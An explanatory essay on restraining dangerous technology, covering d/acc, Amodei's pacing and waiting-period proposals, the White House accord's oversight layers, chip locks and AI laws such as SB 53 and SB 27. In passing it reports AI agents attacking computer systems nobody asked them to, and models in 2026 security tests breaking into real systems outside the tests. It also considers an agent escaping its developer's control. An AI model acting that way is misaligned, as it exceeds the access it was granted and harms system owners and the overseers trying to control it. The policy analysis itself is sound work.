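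Recursive self-improvement could make the concentration worse, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research might pull further ahead every month. The same technology could also free rulers from depending on other people, since an army of obedient machines would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup that collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

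Andreessen also fears concentrated power when a government he distrusts has it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. In response, he wants American companies to build AI as fast as they can, but says they must not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture". Someone would have to enforce that limit, and if the companies did achieve dominance, someone would have to keep them and their government from abusing it.

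### Controls on a few inputs

Most proposals for restraint do not require anything close to constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom lists narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the world's civilian nuclear plants with a few hundred inspectors. They do not need to monitor private conversations, and they would have too little power to run a country even if they all became corrupt.

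Narrow powers also offer only limited protection. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Bostrom warns that targeted measures cover only some dangers and may not last.

Narrow controls may also expand. As training methods improve, a dangerous AI model can be trained on fewer chips, so inspectors have to watch more buildings. If a few home computers were ever enough, only general surveillance would work. Supporters of chip controls should therefore say in advance at what point they would abandon the controls and rely on defences instead.

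### Which safeguards have a record

Courts have stopped some abuses of power. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ordered him to return them. But judges often defer to governments when people are frightened. In 1944 the Court had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

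Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, also have a mixed record. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on a new power to collect business records, then renewed it several times while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect millions of Americans' phone records. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it, and let the power lapse in 2020. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote, but the votes did little to limit the power until the public knew how it was being used.

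Disclosure laws let White and POGO count the money that companies report, but not the money that passes through nonprofits that keep their donors secret.

Size thresholds protect small firms in labour and tax law, but they are new in AI law. California's rules for the largest developers took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to know whether companies will stay below the thresholds or whether lawmakers will lower them.

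Other safeguards are still mainly proposals. Researchers have proposed AI chips that could prove how much computing a training run used without revealing anything else about it, which would let inspectors check that a company obeyed a limit without seeing its secrets. An international AI agency could also be required to get the consent of several rival countries before it acted, so that none of them could use it against the others. But any one of those countries could then block action in an emergency.

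## Speeding up protection instead of everything

Speeding up protection against a dangerous technology mostly takes money, while slowing the technology itself takes power over the people who want to build it. Speeding up protection might therefore appeal to people who fear both the technology and its regulators.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom used the term *differential technological development* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. He thought nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

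Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it. One of them, Anders Sandberg, gives examples of all three in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*:

- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that open only with a code. (The military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.)
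- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing its source, as vaccines do for viruses.
- *Substitutes* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

Suppose a dangerous technology is six years away and the defence against it is ten years away, which leaves four years without protection. If extra money doubled the speed of work on the defence, it would arrive in five years, before the technology. If the money raised the speed by only a quarter, the defence would take eight years, and closing the gap would also require delaying the technology by two years. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology operates on a large scale, which is another reason to start slowly.

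Speeding up takes much less agreement than slowing down. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing here, because a good project needs only one funder who recognises its value. A delay can fail if a single developer refuses to take part, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that the necessary coordination may be hard.

Encryption is a good example of the strategy under favourable conditions. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most common methods, so they designed new ones to resist it. NIST published the first standards for these in 2024, before anyone was known to have such a computer. Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a protection acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict.

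### Defence and freedom

Buterin expanded this idea into a programme he calls d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *My techno-optimism* he agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology is very harmful, but argues that "maximize profit" alone will not lead people to the right technologies.

He values defence because it protects freedom as well as safety. Where attacking is easy, people need a strong protector, who may end up ruling them. Small communities that can defend themselves easily don't need one. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many people long lived beyond the reach of any state. Good defences also give governments fewer reasons to use force. For example, the faster a vaccine arrives, the weaker the case for locking people in their homes.

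Mountains and nuclear weapons also protect the rulers of North Korea, however. Easy defence favours freedom only if ordinary people can use it, including against their own government. This is why Buterin insists on decentralisation and wants tools that work without anyone having to trust the authorities. He divides them into four classes:

| Class | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local energy |
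| Biological | Pandemics | Air filters, rapid tests, vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where it is easy to agree who the attacker is | Secure phone chips, encryption |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about this | Prediction markets, Community Notes |

(Community Notes is a system on the social network X that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree both find the correction helpful.)

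### Clean air against an engineered virus

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a new virus reaching a city in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. A day after scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive themselves. Two months later the virus has disappeared, without a lockdown.

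Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that number. Suppose also that the 60% who follow the advice infect 70% fewer people than they otherwise would. The average number of people each case infects is then

3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87

Because this number is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. If it starts with 100 cases, the tenth round of infection brings about 25 new ones. With only clean air it would bring about 5,800, with only masks and staying home about 25,000, and with no protection 5.9 million. Early detection also reduces the number of patients. When cases triple every round, noticing the virus three rounds sooner leaves a twenty-seventh as many to deal with.

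A government or terrorist group with a political aim has less reason to release a virus if it will infect hundreds of people instead of millions. Someone who only wants to kill may try anyway, but the filters, unlike the police, work without anyone having to identify that person first.

Attackers can adapt, though. If each case normally infected six people, the same measures would only reduce that to 1.74, and the virus would still spread. Air filters would do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

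The evidence on clean air is promising but mixed. In 2022 Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that students in mechanically ventilated ones had at least 74% fewer COVID-19 infections, though the ventilated schools may have differed in other ways. A small randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2024, found no statistically significant drop in respiratory infections when residents had air purifiers in their rooms. But residents also spend time in shared rooms, so the trial was a weak test of filtering a whole building.

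Even if the filters work well, the market will provide too few of them. Suppose a café owner could install filters for $2,000 a year. Fewer sick days among the staff would save the owner $500, while customers and the people they would have infected would gain $5,000. The owner would lose $1,500 a year, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. The owner would probably struggle to recover that loss through higher prices, because customers can't see whether the air is clean and most of the people they would have infected never visit the café.

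Someone else therefore has to pay or make the owner pay. A government could subsidise the filters from taxes or require them in its building code, as cities once required connections to sewers. Either way, the protection depends on binding rules, even though neither option slows a dangerous technology.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen asks how exactly the market should change so that safety becomes more profitable, a question he thinks Buterin leaves open. He says the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. One answer is to promise a reward in advance. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to supply them. But such a promise works only when the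 donors can describe what they want before it exists.

### Technologies that serve both sides

It can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. The ability to kill doesn't distinguish offensive technologies from defensive ones either, because a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine.

Experts also misjudge how research could be used. Sandberg recounts how Soviet censors in the 1960s let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design a stealth bomber. Even a real defence can encourage attack, since a country with a good missile shield might strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union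 agreed to limit such shields in 1972.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the mathematician John von Neumann thought in 1955 that technologies were so intertwined that only ending all technological progress could hold back the harmful ones in the long run. The phase-out of CFCs suggests that he was too pessimistic, because it left the rest of chemistry alone. His argument is stronger for tools with many uses.

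Buterin replies that people also disagree about what counts as freedom, yet the idea is still useful. That is a good answer for air filters, which hardly anyone could use as a weapon, but a much weaker one for general AI, which can design a vaccine or a pathogen. MIRI would stop superintelligence before any other technology, while in 2002 Bostrom put it among the technologies to speed up, because it could help against many other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually.

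Buterin favours AI that works as a tool under close human control over AI that acts on its own. Eventually he would like people to connect their brains to computers, so that they remain part of any superintelligence. Nielsen is more pessimistic, arguing that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the software is open to everyone, because only a tiny fraction of people can modify it. Tools that wait for instructions may also lose customers to AI agents that finish the work alone.

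In some areas, defence may fail no matter how much people spend on it. Nielsen defines "recipes for ruin" as black balls that would be trivial to make if anyone knew how. He considers d/acc very sensible if there are none. If there are some, he calls it a good start but thinks the only sensible protection is never to discover them, and a programme of faster invention does not provide that protection.

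Buterin argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that strong defences in one area can compensate for weak ones in another. This is true only of the total risk. If hacking and engineered viruses each carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, perfect computer security would roughly halve the total risk but leave the risk from viruses at 5%.

### Who decides what to speed up

Someone has to choose which protections to fund. Buterin trusts neither profit nor a central committee to do this, and he has evidence that others share his distrust of central control. When he asked his followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised by one group or delayed for ten years, large majorities chose delay, whichever group held the monopoly. Nielsen points out that this answer could be expected from people who follow the creator of a decentralised currency.

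One alternative is *quadratic funding*, in which many small donors decide how to divide a large donor's money. If people give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

If a hundred people gave $1 each, their project would receive $10,000, whereas a project with a single $100 contribution would receive only $100. The large donor who matches the contributions pays the difference between what people gave and what the project receives, usually scaled down to fit a budget. The formula favors projects that help many people a little, as public goods do.

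Buterin admits that this has often become a popularity contest, in which visible projects win and the obscure software they depend on gets nothing. People also cannot vote against a harmful project, so a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. Many people hated his proposal to let donors pay to reduce a project's funding. His newer method, *deep funding*, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time and uses AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of others. This may improve funding choices, but it cannot stop a company from building something dangerous with its own money.

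### Two backstops for AI

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people working on AI safety. They said that d/acc might work if strong AI were 50 years away, but that superintelligence could arrive within about six years, before the defences were ready. In his 2025 essay, he therefore considers two ways to restrain AI.

Buterin starts with liability for harm. He would hold users liable as far as possible, because they decide what the AI does, and turn to developers and the companies that run the models when users cannot pay. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give a laboratory a strong reason to protect its DNA synthesiser from hackers. But no laboratory could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source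 of an AI disaster.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week and would stop working if any of the three refused. The same signatures would unlock all of these chips, so nobody could exempt an ally or an army. The scheme would not affect laptops and phones.

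If AI's computing needs halve every eight months, as estimated earlier, developers would make up for a 90% cut in available computing power in about 27 months and a 99% cut in about 53. These figures are rough, and it might take developers longer because they also need computing power to discover better methods. Buterin calls both backstops temporary because he expects that in five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

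The chip lock is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, because any one of the three bodies could shut down industrial AI everywhere. A country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock. Buterin proposes random inspections, which would require that country's consent.

Without the chip lock, d/acc is compatible even with the no-restraint thesis. Paying for vaccines does not restrict AI developers, and liability applies only after harm. The lock is selective restraint, because chipmakers would have to install it before any catastrophe, and using it would slow AI but leave most other technologies alone. Buterin says he would support the lock if he were convinced that liability was not enough. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9%.

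### What people have built so far

Projects under the d/acc name have mostly been small. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, has supported open-source vaccines and research on airborne disease. In 2024 the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a defensive acceleration programme that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Buterin acknowledged in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were still proprietary.

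The AI company Anthropic made a much larger defensive effort. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of the model's hacking abilities. It instead gave 50 partner organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of this initiative, Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million.

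Glasswing is differential but hardly decentralised, since its protection came from one company deciding who got the model first. The head start may also have been short. Epoch AI reports that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

### Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more

Defenders have the more visible results so far. According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to make 271 additional security fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Cyber Magazine (2026) reported in July that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws across Glasswing's partners, and that Anthropic had invited another 150 organisations to join. But in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very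 much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims.

Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If a company updates 99% of its 1,000 computers, ten remain vulnerable, and an attacker may need only one. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to help attackers more for now. He reasons that an attacking AI can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or fails. A defending AI has no clear signal of success and works on live systems, where a mistaken change could shut down the business it protects. A person therefore has to check its actions, which slows the defence. Britain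 still plans to use AI agents to defend its networks, and Computer Weekly reports that these might eventually find and counter weaknesses without a human.

Chismon's argument is plausible, but the evidence Martin reported in September did not yet show more attacks. Software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Better defences could explain this, but attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or victims may not have noticed attacks. In November America's Government Accountability Office said AI benefits both attackers and defenders, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026).

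Fixing software also leaves simpler weaknesses open. During security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. The number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Better measures are how often attackers succeed and how long known weaknesses stay open on the computers people use.

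## Frontier AI: attempts to slow a race by agreement and by law

Since September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have said they want to improve their models more slowly to allow time to install better defences against AI. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't, so the companies have looked for agreements among themselves and for laws that would bind them all.

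### Why Amodei changed his mind

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful. He compares looking for the dangers of advanced AI in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

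This resembles Bostrom's case for a short, late pause. It is a good argument about research but less convincing about politics. Amodei also wants more time for the public to debate how to use AI, and people could have used extra time for that in 2023, however weak the models were.

Two developments worried Amodei in 2026. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. In incidents at several companies, AI agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

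He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

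Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedded evaluators. The other steps depend on these evaluators, since companies are unlikely to trust a limit that nobody can check. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where some regulators' staff work inside the banks they supervise. But inspectors inside a bank do not always prevent disaster. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023. Evaluators at an AI company can likewise report a problem, but somebody else has to make the company fix it.

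### A wait of 14 days

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of AI progress more generally.

The speed limit is meant to separate ordinary uses of AI in research from dangerous ones. For years, developers have used models for small jobs such as filtering data. At the other extreme, AI might one day keep improving itself without any human understanding what it was doing, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. Under his proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

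Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. He said it had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its own systems.

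At today's pace, a 14-day wait does little to slow a company down. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old model does. A company that has to keep using the old model for 14 days gets through only a week's worth of the faster work, so its next model arrives a week late. A wait of 60 to 90 days would make the next model 30 to 45 days late.

The wait would matter much more if AI research became extremely fast. Even if each model could train its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to about four. Anthropic's rule therefore does little to slow development now, but it would somewhat limit a runaway process if the company still followed it.

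### Slower or stopped

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay catastrophe by 84 days. This generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If research continued at half speed, as in the example above, the delay would be 42 days. The longer waits that Amodei recommends for everyone would add six to nine months.

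Häggström compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström described the plan as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needed to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He reports that Mowshowitz and Buterin also criticised the writer Scott Alexander's argument against stopping unilaterally.

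Amodei's case for continuing to develop AI rests partly on his hope of a race to the top. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A company that stopped developing AI would have fewer recruits and less influence of this kind. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

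Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but warns that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. Mowshowitz's larger objection is that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. If so, a race in which every company caught up with Anthropic would still end badly.

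The dispute depends heavily on how dangerous it is to continue. A company that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks its presence makes its rivals safer, has a reasonable case for staying in the race. If the risk were 50%, small improvements in its rivals' safety could hardly justify building the technology. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

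### How the other companies responded

Altman, Hassabis and Musk quickly endorsed a slower pace, which required little of them, while Huang argued for moving as fast as possible. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might reduce pressure from investors, but it does not postpone any model. Basu reports that, on the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. It was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

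Google, Meta and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in signing the White House accord. At the signing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Promising to control models better interferes less with commercial competition than promising to train them later. In early December, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic in calling for strict legal limits, but The Straits Times's account of Anthropic's delay mentions no rival that postponed a training run in response.

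Anthropic's critics suspect it wants rules that would protect its position. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would make more such accusations, including that his frightening scenarios were marketing.

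Anthropic could gain from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, but that motive doesn't easily explain two of Amodei's positions. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government does, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would probably prefer a single national law that shielded it from lawsuits.

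### Four layers of control

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September agreed to the same structure of oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its potential for hacking and for biological or chemical attacks.
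- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

If one layer failed, another might catch the mistake. But the layers are not independent, because the internal team, the auditor and the board committee may all rely on the same measurements. If each of the four layers independently missed one serious fault in ten, only one fault in 10,000 would get past them all. But if the tests cannot detect a fault, three more layers of people reading the results will not find it.

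The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still train its next model as soon as it had the chips. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense but promised to follow the measures anyway. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility.

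Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication who has criticised techno-optimism, holds that the industry cannot police itself. The accord illustrates the problem, since the companies that profit from a release would also choose the auditor, receive the audit and decide what to do about it. A board committee can insist on caution, but its members also owe duties to shareholders. The administration can reply that the companies know far more about their models than any official does, and that rules written now could soon be out of date. That is a good reason to let companies design the controls, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether they have broken their own promises.

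### Why companies can't just agree

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a good motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The law also protects safety in some cases, because an agreement to slow down can hide dangers as well as prevent them. In 1969 the Justice Department accused America's largest carmakers of agreeing to hold back from developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

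*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after they had understood the danger and taken adequate precautions. Such a pause would be better targeted than one with a fixed date, because it would begin when there was evidence of a problem.

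Alaga and Schuett consider pauses ranging from voluntary ones under public pressure to ones required by law, and they name antitrust as a major obstacle. A company that stops on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, and one that obeys a law has a good defence. The legal danger is greatest when rivals agree privately to stop at the same time, though such an agreement could reassure each company that the others will slow down.

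A government can remove the antitrust obstacle without writing a detailed safety law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under its supervision with some protection from antitrust suits. A similar exemption could let AI companies coordinate training dates and waiting periods, but not prices or wages. It would still need outside inspectors, because companies allowed to discuss delays could also discuss how to divide the market.

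### The argument from China

The administration's strongest argument against slowing down is that China might not slow down too. AI could bring great military and economic power, and whoever leads will influence how other countries use it. If the United States slowed down alone, the extra safety at American companies might not help much, because a less careful developer could build the most powerful system. The administration called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters.

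Amodei shares much of this worry. He rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs three bills on the subject, and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Amodei and Huang, whose company Nvidia sells these chips, have disagreed about China all year.

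The disagreement is largely about how to use a lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If China continued at full speed, a six-week delay would use up nearly a quarter of that lead, and a one-year delay would put China six months ahead. Export controls could lengthen the lead, and a delay would shorten it less if Chinese developers depended on copying American models. But staying ahead would not make anyone safer if every new danger were a reason to hurry and no lead were ever long enough to use for safety.

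The United States and China have taken a small step towards cooperation on AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, confirmed both. Before another summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also let the countries share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

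The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate unless Washington warned it quickly. But the channel doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on both sides answering, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

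### The laws already in force

California and the European Union have binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would go further. The operations in this table are the calculations a computer performs while training a model:

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | California's SB 27 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Duties for general models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Introduced in December 2026 |
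| Main target | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | General models that took more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in a year |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Limit the computing power used for research, and wait before using new models in it |
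| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million or a share of revenue, whichever is higher, per violation per day |

SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are valuable because a company could use a model to build its successor long before the public heard of either. But a developer that published a weak safety plan and followed it would meet its main duty under the law. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company that spends billions on training.

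The EU can impose much larger fines and can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. Its rules concern mainly models that companies offer to others, so they cover less of the research that stays inside a laboratory in San Francisco. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The delay would not remove the duties of companies that train the largest models.

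Neither law in force limits the pace of AI progress. They may still slow it slightly, since careful testing takes time, and they give governments information they would need to set a speed limit. Anyone who says they have already stopped the race or ruined American AI is exaggerating.

### Washington against the states

Federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. Technology companies have sought this for AI because a start-up may struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

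Amodei objected in 2025 that Congress would block state laws and put nothing in their place. Newer proposals offer something in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Three years is much shorter than ten, but Amodei feared that AI agents might become able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If Congress wrote a weak standard and the danger then grew, states could not respond until the three years ended. Mowshowitz sees some room for pre-emption on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated pictures. It is easier to justify there because different labels in every state would be a nuisance and a mistake would be easy to correct.

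The federal government has moved faster to limit state regulation of AI than to regulate AI itself. In June 2026, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had proved that AI models were strategically important tools. He asked Trump to go beyond an existing executive order and require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the Act, introduced in the House, could become America's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

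Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh expects a debate over whether federal rules should be a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they cannot exceed. Democratic majorities make it harder to pass pre-emption without safety rules attached, but Trump could still veto strict rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

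### A speed limit for California

State Senator Josh Becker announced SB 27, a bill to slow AI development, on 4 December. *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* presents it as the first of its kind. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and would require a waiting period like Amodei's. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait. From July 2027, a state agency could also limit the rate of progress in other ways.

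The two measures would have their main effects at different times. Suppose a company uses 80% of its computing power for research and the cap is 40%. The cap immediately halves the computing power available for research. If the company's total computing power quadruples every year, research regains the lost amount after six months. From then on, the company stays roughly six months behind where it would have been. A waiting period has less effect at first, but matters more as AI takes over more of the research.

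Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think that, on quite optimistic assumptions, it might gain a year or so. They work with the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. They also list serious weaknesses:

- The limits don't cover work with models that took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. As methods improve, a new small model can outperform an older large one, so a company could do its research with small models.
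- A start-up could use the latest models for research without waiting and pass the results back to the large developer.
- Independent checks of companies' reports on their computing power would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- The limits may arrive too late. One of the project's forecasters thinks it as likely as not that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027.

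The exemption for small models is the most damaging. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model just below the threshold would perform as well as one that took eight times as much computing power two years earlier. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. But a lower threshold would eventually cover university laboratories and small companies, unless the law continued to apply only to developers that spend heavily on research.

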